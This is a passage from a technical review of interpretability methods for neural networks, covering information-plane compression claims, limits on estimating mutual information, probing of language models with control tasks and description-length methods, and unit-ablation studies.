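| Exact calculation for units that switch on at random | Four small layers, 12-input task | No |
| Only the class that the network chooses | Several types | No |

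Of the 20 studies in the review's main table, five found no compression and nine had mixed results. Six argued against a causal link between compression and generalisation, two argued for it, and one found evidence both ways. Geiger warns that studies using different estimators do not strictly contradict one another, since their plots show different quantities under the same axis labels.

He also points to networks designed to be invertible, which lose no information about their input yet classify well. They are the clearest counterexample to the claim that a network must compress to generalise, because the argument does not depend on any estimator of mutual information.

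The vertical axis of the plane is less problematic because information about the label is finite, but estimates of it can also be wrong. Fano's inequality, which relates errors to uncertainty, gives a simple check. With ten equally likely digits, a network that is right 96.93% of the time must have at least 3.0 bits of information about the label in every layer, out of a possible 3.32. One study in the review reports this accuracy on MNIST but an estimate of about 1 bit for the last layer, which must be wrong.

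### How much information a sample can establish

The error caused by a limited sample can be negligible for a pair of units, about 0.005 bits in the 2015 matching study, but for whole layers it can make the result worthless, and better estimators can only partly help. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester (2018; later published with Karl Stratos) proved a limit on every method that makes no assumptions about the distribution. Any lower bound on the mutual information that such a method guarantees with high confidence can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of samples.

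*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the limit as simply log N. With 10,000 images, a guaranteed lower bound then cannot exceed log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. Guaranteeing 50 bits would require 2⁵⁰ images, about 10¹⁵.

A rough version of the argument shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a researcher records a layer's activations for 10,000 images and finds that all of them differ. They may come from a distribution with unlimited entropy, or from a fixed list of 10 billion equally likely patterns, since 10,000 random draws from such a list contain a repeat only about 0.5% of the time. The entropy of the list is log₂ 10¹⁰, or 33.2 bits. Because the samples look the same in both cases, a method that is rarely wrong cannot give a lower bound above 33.2 bits in either. This limit is looser than log N, but it also grows logarithmically with the number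 of samples.

The limit does not affect every use of the plane. Information about ten classes never exceeds 3.32 bits, well below 13.3. The limit also does not apply to the 12-input task, because the researchers know the probability of each of the 4,096 patterns and do not have to infer anything from a sample. Assumptions about the distribution, such as a known form of noise, can also allow stronger conclusions, but those conclusions depend on the assumptions being correct.

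The limit is a serious obstacle to measuring information about natural images. To show that a layer fell from 200 bits to 100, a researcher has to establish the 200-bit figure, and no realistic collection of images can do that without assumptions. In Geiger's survey, the estimates for many wide and convolutional layers stay near the logarithm of the sample size throughout training, which shows only that almost no two images shared a combination of bins.

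### The compression claim in 2025 and 2026

Binary networks offer a fairer test because their hidden units output only 0 or 1, so the mutual information is finite without added noise or arbitrary bins. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 binary networks on the original 12-input task, MNIST, clothing images and CIFAR-10.

Nothnagel and Geiger first worked out which layers they could measure. Their estimator counts how often each pattern of 0s and 1s occurs, so it needs many more samples than there are likely patterns. In a test with 1,000 artificial samples, it began to underestimate the entropy at seven or eight units and levelled off at log₂ 1,000, about 10 bits, however many units they added. They conclude that about 800 samples are enough for seven binary units and 10,000 for ten. Several earlier studies of binary and low-precision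 networks fall far outside these limits. By their count, one used 60,000 samples for layers of 20 binary units, which have about a million possible patterns.

Within these limits, compression was common. In most experiments, a layer's information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. In one network trained on MNIST, it ended just above log₂ 10 bits, which suggests that the last hidden layer produced roughly one pattern for each digit. This network classified 96.8% of the test images correctly.

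These results do not confirm the two phases reported in 2017, however. In the networks whose paths Nothnagel and Geiger plot, information about the input was highest at the first epoch, so there was no initial rise. They suggest that small random weights produce random, high-entropy patterns in a binary network, whereas in a tanh network they produce outputs near zero that occupy only a few bins. Their measure also counts any final value below the maximum as compression, even if the fall came in the first epochs or was later partly reversed.

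To test the link with generalisation, they varied the strength of weight decay and correlated the final information about the input with accuracy on held-out data. They report 19 rank correlations for different tasks, designs and layers. Networks that kept less information were significantly more accurate in four of these and significantly less accurate in twelve, while the other three showed no clear relation. The correlations ranged from −0.76 for one design on MNIST to 0.86 for another on clothing images.

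On the 12-input task, where the claim began, all four layers showed lower accuracy with more compression. Two of these layers, with eight and ten units, were too wide for a reliable estimate, but the other two were not. Nothnagel and Geiger's explanation is that a layer can lose information either by discarding what is irrelevant or by becoming too crude for the task, as happens when weight decay is very strong. I(X; T) falls in both cases. The networks were small, and the results do not rule out a more consistent relation in large ones, where nobody can yet measure I(X; T) reliably.

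Other recent work holds that the compression phase happens only under certain conditions. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) states that compression is not universal and that binned estimates can track clustering. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the inconsistent findings to estimators that are very sensitive to their settings, but says the bottleneck continues to inspire research on generalisation. The narrower claim that some networks cluster their inputs by class during training is well supported, and researchers can check it directly from distances between activations.

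The plane may still help spot particular problems. In one of Nothnagel and Geiger's networks for clothing images, the last hidden layer lost information about the input early in training and then regained it, until it held about as much as the layer before. In a network without noise, a layer can hold as much information as the one before it only if it gives a different pattern for every pattern it receives, so the last layer was probably just recoding the previous one and adding nothing. Nothnagel and Geiger say that confirming this would require looking at the activations.

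## Probing language models: information that is present but hard to read out

A layer that only recodes the previous one adds no information, but it can make the information much easier to use. In the smallest example, two units each store a random bit, A and B, and the label Y is their parity, which is 1 if exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. A second layer of two rectified units computes A + B and max(0, A + B − 1).

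| A | B | Parity Y | A + B | max(0, A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Knowing unit A alone does not help to predict the label Y, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true of unit B. Each unit therefore has 0 correlation and 0 bits of mutual information with Y. The two units together determine Y, so the layer has 1 bit of mutual information with it.

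A linear classifier, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability, cannot extract that bit. A positive weight on A improves the prediction when B is 0 but worsens it when B is 1. The average loss is lowest when both weights are zero, and the classifier then assigns a probability of 0.5 to Y = 1 in all four cases.

After the second layer the task is easy, because Y equals the first unit's output minus twice the second unit's. Mutual information does not reflect this improvement, since both layers carry 1 bit of information about Y. Information about the input falls from 2 bits to 1.5, because the second layer gives the same output for the two middle rows.

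A claim that a network "contains information" about a label can therefore refer to one unit, to the whole layer, or to what a particular reader can extract. A reader is any model that takes the layer's activations as input, such as a researcher's classifier or the network's own next layer. In this example, one unit has 0 bits of information about the label and the whole layer has 1 bit, while a linear classifier can extract 0 bits from the first layer and 1 bit from the second.

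### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, measured what a linear reader can extract from each layer of an image network. Their probe predicts the class of the image from the layer's activations h:

predicted probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, W and b, and leaves the network unchanged.

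Alain and Bengio chose linear probes over mutual information because of the data processing inequality. Whether a photograph of the savannah contains a lion is at most one bit of information, and no layer can add to the information the photograph provides about it. They compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the bytes in an image file. The printout contains more information, but a person could not decipher it quickly enough to act on it. An image classifier ends in a linear classifier, so training has to make the classes linearly separable by the last layer, and a linear probe measures how nearly separable they are at each earlier layer. Fitting a linear probe also has no false minima, which is one reason Alain and Bengio put off using probes with several layers.

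In ResNet-50, a residual network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, the probe's error fell from 99% on the input to 94% after the first residual block and 31% after the last. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over its positions, so the probe received 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. Part of the improvement may come from the extra numbers, but not all of it can, because the error also fell from 77% to 51% over six successive blocks with 1,024 channels each.

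Probes can also reveal faults that don't show up in a network's overall performance. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 layers with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network learned to classify digits, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers.

A layer can improve a probe's score without having learned anything. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random. This makes a probe's score harder to interpret when the labels are not the ones the network learned to predict. Researchers trained probes on language models to predict grammatical labels, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, and often took high accuracy as evidence that the model had learned grammar.

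### What the sentence already contains

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that if probing means estimating mutual information, it cannot support that conclusion. Let T be the grammatical label and R the model's representation of a word in its sentence. A probe's cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label, then has three parts:

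cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + error of the probe

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits this decomposition to Zhu and Rudzicz. The error measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative, so H(T) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information. A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best probe available, even if it is large, although the usual advice was to keep probes simple.

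The next step uses the data processing inequality. BERT is deterministic, so its representation cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence S does. If BERT also gives a different vector to every word in every context, someone could in principle work backwards from the vector to the sentence, so the representation cannot contain less information either. Therefore

I(T; R) = I(T; S)

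The assumption that different sentences get different vectors is mild, because there are infinitely more possible vectors than sentences. A researcher therefore knows the answer before training a probe, and the answer would be the same for an untrained network that kept its inputs distinct. Mutual information stayed at 12 bits in the noiseless information plane networks for the same reason.

Pimentel and colleagues still ran the experiment, on a multilingual version of BERT and 11 languages. They compared it with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and so estimated what the context adds. For each estimate they trained 50 deep probes and kept the one that did best on validation data. Their two tasks were parts of speech and grammatical relations, such as subject or object. The table gives three of the languages, in bits:

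| Language and task | Entropy of the label | Left with fastText | Left with BERT | Gain from BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, parts of speech | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| English, relations | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Korean, parts of speech | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Korean, relations | 4.17 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Turkish, parts of speech | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Turkish, relations | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 |

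BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the 11 languages, and by less than 9% of the label's entropy. On relations, it beat fastText in all 11, by margins from 1.2% in Turkish to 12.2% in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at most 12% more information about syntax than a simple baseline.

These percentages make the contribution of context look small because they are shares of the label's whole entropy, and the word alone accounts for most of that entropy. In English, fastText left some uncertainty about relations, and BERT removed more than half of it.

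The negative gains must be errors in estimating mutual information, because BERT's vector identifies the word and so cannot have less information than a fixed vector for that word. The Turkish estimate must be off by at least 0.13 bits, which Pimentel and colleagues attribute to limited training data. So even the best of 50 large probes was partly measuring how easy the representation was to learn from. Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make grammar easier to extract and urge researchers to study ease of extraction instead, but they do not define it. Three slightly earlier papers contain ways to measure it.

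### Random labels as a control

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it for every occurrence of the word. In this control task, "love" might always be an adverb. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Bullinaria's random groups of words served much the same purpose in 1997.

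They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of fixed word vectors. On the first recurrent layer, a linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was therefore much better at memorising random labels but barely better at predicting grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

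Selectivity and accuracy also ranked ELMo's two recurrent layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can more easily identify the word from the first layer, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

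Pimentel and colleagues ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, when learning a language involves memorising many words. Another problem is that selectivity depends on how clearly the representation identifies the word, as well as on the probe's capacity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting the language model got 74.48% of the random labels right, 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. It was the worst of the probes compared when judged by selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone.

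### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much work it takes to reach a given accuracy. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. The total cost in bits is

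code length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label)

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of classes and the sum runs over all the later labels.

For example, take 1,000 yes-or-no labels. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after seeing 100 of them, the code takes 100 + 900 × 0.152 = 237 bits. If a second probe, trained on a different representation, gives it only 0.6 at that point and reaches 0.9 after 500, the code takes 471 bits. Both probes may end with the same accuracy, but the first representation was much easier to learn from.

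Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. Layer 0 holds ELMo's fixed word vectors.

| Layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real (thousand bits) | Code length, random (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, though it needed far more data. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of the ten probe settings, but the code was never shorter for them. A second version of the method directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that save fewer bits than they use. It also gave a simpler probe for the real labels, cutting two hidden layers of 1,000 units to 33 and 49 units, compared with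 214 and 137 for the random labels.

ELMo's first recurrent layer ranks above its second by code length but below it by selectivity. These results are compatible because parts of speech are easier to learn from the first layer, and so are random labels, which lowers its selectivity. Which of these facts matters depends on the research question.

*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses description-length probing because ordinary probe results depend heavily on the probe's settings. The method reduces that dependence, but the researcher still chooses the type of probe. In the parity example, the code length with a linear probe at the first layer would never fall below 1 bit per label, however many labels the sender had already transmitted.

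### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the reader part of the definition. Let V be the set of predictors that the reader is allowed to use, for example all linear classifiers. Every V must let the reader ignore the input if that works better. Then

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f(Y given X), over all predictors f in V

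H_V(Y) = the same, when the reader does not receive X

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The last quantity is the usable information from X to Y. If V contains every possible predictor, it equals mutual information. If Y is a number and V contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian spread, it equals the variance of Y times the fraction of that variance the prediction explains, which for a single unit is the squared correlation. Correlation therefore assumes a linear predictor, whereas mutual information allows any predictor.

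Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. The data processing inequality holds because an unlimited reader could do any processing itself, so it gains nothing when the signal is processed first. A limited reader may not be able to do that processing, so it can gain. In the parity example, a linear classifier cannot compute max(0, A + B − 1), so the second layer raises the usable information from 0 bits to 1. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which determines the original text just as well as the decrypted version does. A reader that understands only plain language can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message.

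Restricting the reader to a suitably simple family also makes estimation practical, because the error then typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples. By contrast, a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information can grow only with the logarithm of n.

Xu and colleagues tested the measure on videos of two moving handwritten digits. When the digits move by fixed rules, every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so mutual information cannot be used to put shuffled frames in order. Usable information, computed with an image-prediction network as the reader, could be used to recover the order as long as the frames were less than nine steps apart.

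Another of their experiments shows why the classifier used as a reader must be chosen carefully. Some methods try to make decisions fairer by training a representation from which a classifier cannot predict a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender. On three standard datasets, the type of classifier used in training could not predict the attribute, but other types could.

### Does the choice of probe decide the answer?

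In the parity example, the first layer has 0 bits of usable information for a linear probe and 1 bit for a probe with a suitable hidden layer. Both figures are correct, but it is a mistake to report that the layer "does not encode parity" without specifying the probe.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this mistake in discussing probes that predict whether a statement is true. Linear probes succeed in the early and middle layers but do worse in later ones. The decline could mean that the information is gone or that a linear classifier can no longer extract it. Pimentel and colleagues' argument favours the second explanation, since a deterministic network rarely gives two different inputs exactly the same vector.

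In practice, changing the probe often changes the scores more than the conclusions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) probes language models for directions and angles. Non-linear probes raised the accuracy for both LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Qwen stayed ahead, and its scores still rose over the first 20 layers and fell over the last eight. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), replacing a linear probe with one that has a hidden layer raised the score from 0.961 to 0.969 in one Transformer layer and from 0.804 to 0.852 in a layer of Mamba, a different network design. These results are reassuring, but they cover only a few properties, and parity shows that probes do not always agree.

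*Refit the Probe* also studies parity, among other tasks, using networks that had learned to compute it for a string of bits. Probes reached at least 99.97% accuracy, while control probes trained on labels from the wrong strings stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. This gap is too large for the probe's capacity to plausibly explain the high accuracy.

Random labels protect only against the shortcut they imitate. A probe may still rely on something else that correlates with the label, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. The original control, which assigns one random label to each word, still suits parts of speech, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses it for that purpose, but other tasks need other controls.

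*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. As a control, the study trains probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, so they can learn only each position's success rate. All 50 real probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

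*Excess Separability* (2026) requires two baselines for probes that detect whether a model has already seen a set of test questions: random labels, and the best classifier using only surface differences between the seen and unseen questions. Without the second baseline, a probe might only be detecting a difference in style between the two sets.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, uses no control task. It argues that a probe could not succeed from the identity of a word alone. This is true only for words that are new to the probe, because a word determines its letter counts and a probe could memorise them if the same words appeared in training and testing. The study's probe is a single linear layer, which limits memorising but does not rule it out.

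The choice of score also matters. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probes five versions of a model that handles images and text for the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. At one position in the model, selectivity was above 25 percentage points for all five, but the lower bound on mutual information, calculated from the cross-entropy, was 0 for three of them and at most 0.15 nats for the others. A probe that is very confident when it is wrong can pick the right letter more often than chance and still have a worse cross-entropy than a predictor that uses only the letter frequencies. Similarly, for parity, answering 1 whenever A + B is at least 1 is right in three cases out of four, although the usable information for a linear classifier is 0.

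Selectivity can also take odd values. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) followed two small language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, through training. The control scores hardly changed, so raw scores and selectivity showed nearly the same timing for when the models learned each property. But for two measures of sentence structure, selectivity rose steadily yet stayed negative throughout. For some tasks on short word sequences, the control probes did worse than predicting the average, so selectivity was higher than the real probe's score. Reporting both scores, as this study does, lets readers see where such values come from.

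A better reason to choose a probe is that it resembles the part of the network that will receive the information. In the philosophical account given in *Representation in large language models* (2025), a state counts as a representation only if it carries information about something and the language model itself can use that information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise distinguishes the total information in a representation from the information a later model can use.

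On this view, a linear probe is a natural choice at the last layer, where the network's output is linear apart from the softmax. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reports that linear readouts also work surprisingly well deeper inside language models, and that features from sparse autoencoders do not consistently beat them. It proposes that architectural constraints explain this.

A linear probe on a middle layer may miss information that later layers can extract with their non-linear units, as the second layer does with parity. A large probe may extract information that no later layer will extract. Telling these cases apart requires an experiment on the network, such as removing the information from its activations and measuring the effect on its output.

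## Removing units: does the network use what the measure finds?

Suppose the last hidden layer of a small network has two units, and both output 1 for every photograph of a dog and 0 for every other photograph. If half the photographs show dogs, each unit has a correlation of 1 with the label and 1 bit of mutual information with it, the highest values possible. The network answers "dog" when the following score is positive:

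score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ − 0.5

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations and w₁ and w₂ the outgoing weights. For a photograph without a dog, the score is always −0.5 and the answer is correct. For a dog, the score depends on the weights and on which units the researcher removes by setting them to zero:

| Weights w₁, w₂ | Both units present | Without unit 1 | Without unit 2 | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
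| 1, 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

With weights of 1 and 0, the second unit has no effect on the output. Contribution analysis would reveal this because it multiplies each activation by its outgoing weight. With weights of 1 and 1, the units duplicate each other, so the network still recognises dogs after losing either one. With both weights at 0.4, the network needs both units. The two units have the same correlation and mutual information in all three networks, so neither measure can distinguish the networks.

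Removing a unit and measuring the effect on the output, known as ablation, tells them apart only if the researcher also tries removing both units. The result also depends on which measure the researcher uses. Removing one unit from the duplicated network leaves its accuracy unchanged but lowers its score for dogs from 1.5 to 0.5, so a measure of confidence would detect the loss.

### Class selectivity and single units

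Many studies of image networks had drawn attention to units that respond mainly to one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than others. They averaged each unit's activation over the images of each class and calculated

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the average over all the other classes. The index is 0 if a unit is equally active for every class and 1 if it is active for only one.

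Selectivity and mutual information can rank units in opposite orders. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for one class and off for the other nine has a selectivity of 1 and 0.47 bits of mutual information with the class. A unit that is on for five classes and off for the other five has a lower selectivity of 0.38 but 1 bit of mutual information. Morcos and colleagues therefore ran their experiments with both measures.

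They tested three networks: one with two hidden layers for handwritten digits, a convolutional one with 11 layers for CIFAR-10, and a residual one with 50 layers for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero for every test image and recorded how much the test loss rose.

In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. The ImageNet network also showed no sign that selective units mattered more. Mutual information was also a poor predictor of damage, although it had some relation to damage in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

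Part of the −0.428 correlation may come from pooling the layers. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity rises with depth and that removing units from early layers does more damage, so the pooled correlation would be negative even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When they analysed the layers separately, they still found a negative relation in the early layers but none in the later ones. The safest reading is that selectivity does not predict a unit's importance, which is a weaker claim than that selective units are harmful.

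The paper's main subject is how much a network relies on any single unit. When the researchers removed units in random order, networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Across 192 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with various settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Among random selections of 48 settings, the most robust network was also the most accurate 13% of the time (about 2% by chance) and among the five most accurate 83% of the time (about 10% by chance). Robustness is therefore somewhat useful for choosing a network, but the result does not show that relying on fewer units causes poor generalisation, since the training settings could affect both.

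### Damage to individual classes

Removing a unit can sharply lower accuracy on one class while barely changing the average over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed units from AlexNet and a residual network and measured accuracy separately for each class. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Because the average covers 365 classes, the drop for youth hostels lowers it by only 0.06 points.

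Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop among 365 classes will be sizeable partly by chance, but chance should produce gains of similar size, and the largest gains were slight. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of all the units, and this did less damage to any one class. So the specialisation belongs to the units themselves and not to random directions through the same layer.

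Selectivity now predicted importance quite well. Removing a more selective unit caused a larger drop in accuracy on the worst-affected class, even though it still reduced overall accuracy less. The two studies are compatible because a unit can be essential to a few classes out of hundreds while barely affecting average accuracy.

Removing groups of units had larger effects. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one that reduced that class's accuracy most. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. Random removal is a lenient comparison because the procedure selects the units whose removal does the most damage, but the result does show that a class depends on a small group of units rather than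 on one.

Selectivity is a less reliable guide to which class a unit matters to most. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on three networks to predict, from a unit's selectivity for every class, which class its removal would hurt most. When tested on two other networks, the classifier was right only 38% of the time, though this is far above chance for 365 classes. Martin's doctoral thesis, *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (2021), reports a weak association between a unit's selectivity for a class and its importance for that class, and finds that the class a unit matters to most is rarely the one it is most selective for. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some units that were important for most classes, some that were important for a few, and some that were not important for any.

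### Changing selectivity during training

Removing a unit from a finished network cannot show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. Training shaped all the other units on the assumption that this one would be there. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

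A negative α penalises selective units, and a positive α rewards them. Averaging first over the units in each layer and then over the layers keeps wide layers from dominating the average.

The researchers trained 20 networks for each setting. Without the extra term, a residual network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, reached an average selectivity of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.6%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. On CIFAR-10, the researchers could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet even at the smallest positive value of α they tried, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%.

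A network could satisfy the penalty without losing selectivity by rotating its activations so that the selective directions no longer line up with single units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this with canonical correlation, because rotations don't affect it. Networks trained with the penalty differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so the penalty had done more than rotate the layers. This difference doesn't show that selectivity changed. As a more direct check, they searched each layer for the weighted sum of units with the highest selectivity, and this maximum also fell as the penalty increased.

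In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. This is expected, because the output layer has to separate the classes using weighted sums of its inputs. The experiment therefore shows that networks can work without selective *units*, but not that they can work without selective directions near the output.

The timing of selectivity may also matter. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) concludes that selective units are important for learning in the first epochs. This is a little surprising because networks trained with a penalty on selectivity learned as well as ordinary ones or better. However, the penalty did not remove selectivity completely. All of these experiments used image classifiers, and Leavitt and Morcos warn that the results may not hold for other tasks.

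### Removing channels in groups

If two units duplicate each other, a researcher learns little from removing either one. Removing many units together partly solves this problem, and it changes the result for mutual information. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, ranked units by entropy, mutual information with the class and selectivity, then removed them cumulatively in each order. According to Leavitt and Morcos, the paper confirmed the earlier findings for single units, but its cumulative results suggested that selectivity is beneficial after all.

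*Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information*, published in the journal *Entropy*, applies the same idea to three standard image networks, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The study ranks the channels in each layer by their mutual information with the label, I(C; Y), and adds up these values over the layer. It then removes channels from the top of the ranking until the removed channels account for 30%, 50% or 70% of the total. For comparison, it separately removes the same number of channels at random and the same number from the bottom of the ranking. In all three networks, removing the top channels lowered accuracy far more than either alternative, averaged over five training runs.

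Deleting channels also reduces the layer's total activity, which could disturb later layers regardless of what the channels represent. To rule this out, the study repeated the removals and scaled up the remaining activations until their overall size (the square root of the sum of squares) matched the layer's value before the removal. The results were similar.

This control does not rule out every effect of size. Suppose a layer's activations are 3, 1 and 1. Removing the first channel and rescaling gives 0, 2.35 and 2.35, which points in a very different direction from the original. Removing the last channel instead gives 3.15, 1.05 and 0, which points in a similar direction to the original. If informative channels also tend to have the largest activations, removing them would do more damage even after rescaling. Comparing informative and uninformative channels of the same size would show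 whether information matters apart from size.

This finding appears to contradict that of Morcos and colleagues, who found that mutual information predicted a unit's importance poorly. But they removed single units, so duplicates could mask the damage, and they compared units across layers as well as within them. The knockout study removes whole groups of channels from within a layer. Two channels that carry the same information about the label will have similar ranks, so they tend to be removed together. However, the study uses the share of information only to decide when to stop removing channels. Summing the channels' values counts duplicated information twice, so a group with 50% of the total may hold much more or much less than half of what the layer carries about the label.

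### Units shared by translation networks

A researcher can also rank units without labels, by how well they correlate with units in other networks. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* that a unit is probably important if separately trained networks keep learning it. They tested this by removing units.

They trained 18 recurrent networks on United Nations documents: three for each of five languages into which they translated English, and three that only reproduced the English text. Each of the three learned from a different set of 500,000 sentences. The researchers analysed the 500 units in the top layer of the encoder, the half of the network that reads the source sentence, and ranked them in four ways:

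| Ranking | What gives a unit or direction a high rank |
|---|---|
| Maximum correlation | One unit in any other network matches it closely |
| Minimum correlation | Even in the network that matches it worst, some unit comes close |
| Regression | A weighted sum of all the units in another network predicts it well |
| SVCCA | The direction has a high canonical correlation with one in another network |

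They then set units to zero before the other half of the network produced its translation, and scored the translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. In an English–Spanish network, removing the top 50 units by any of the first three rankings lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 or 3 points for the bottom 50. Removing the top five SVCCA directions lowered it by 15 points, so what the networks shared was more concentrated in directions that combine many units than in single units.

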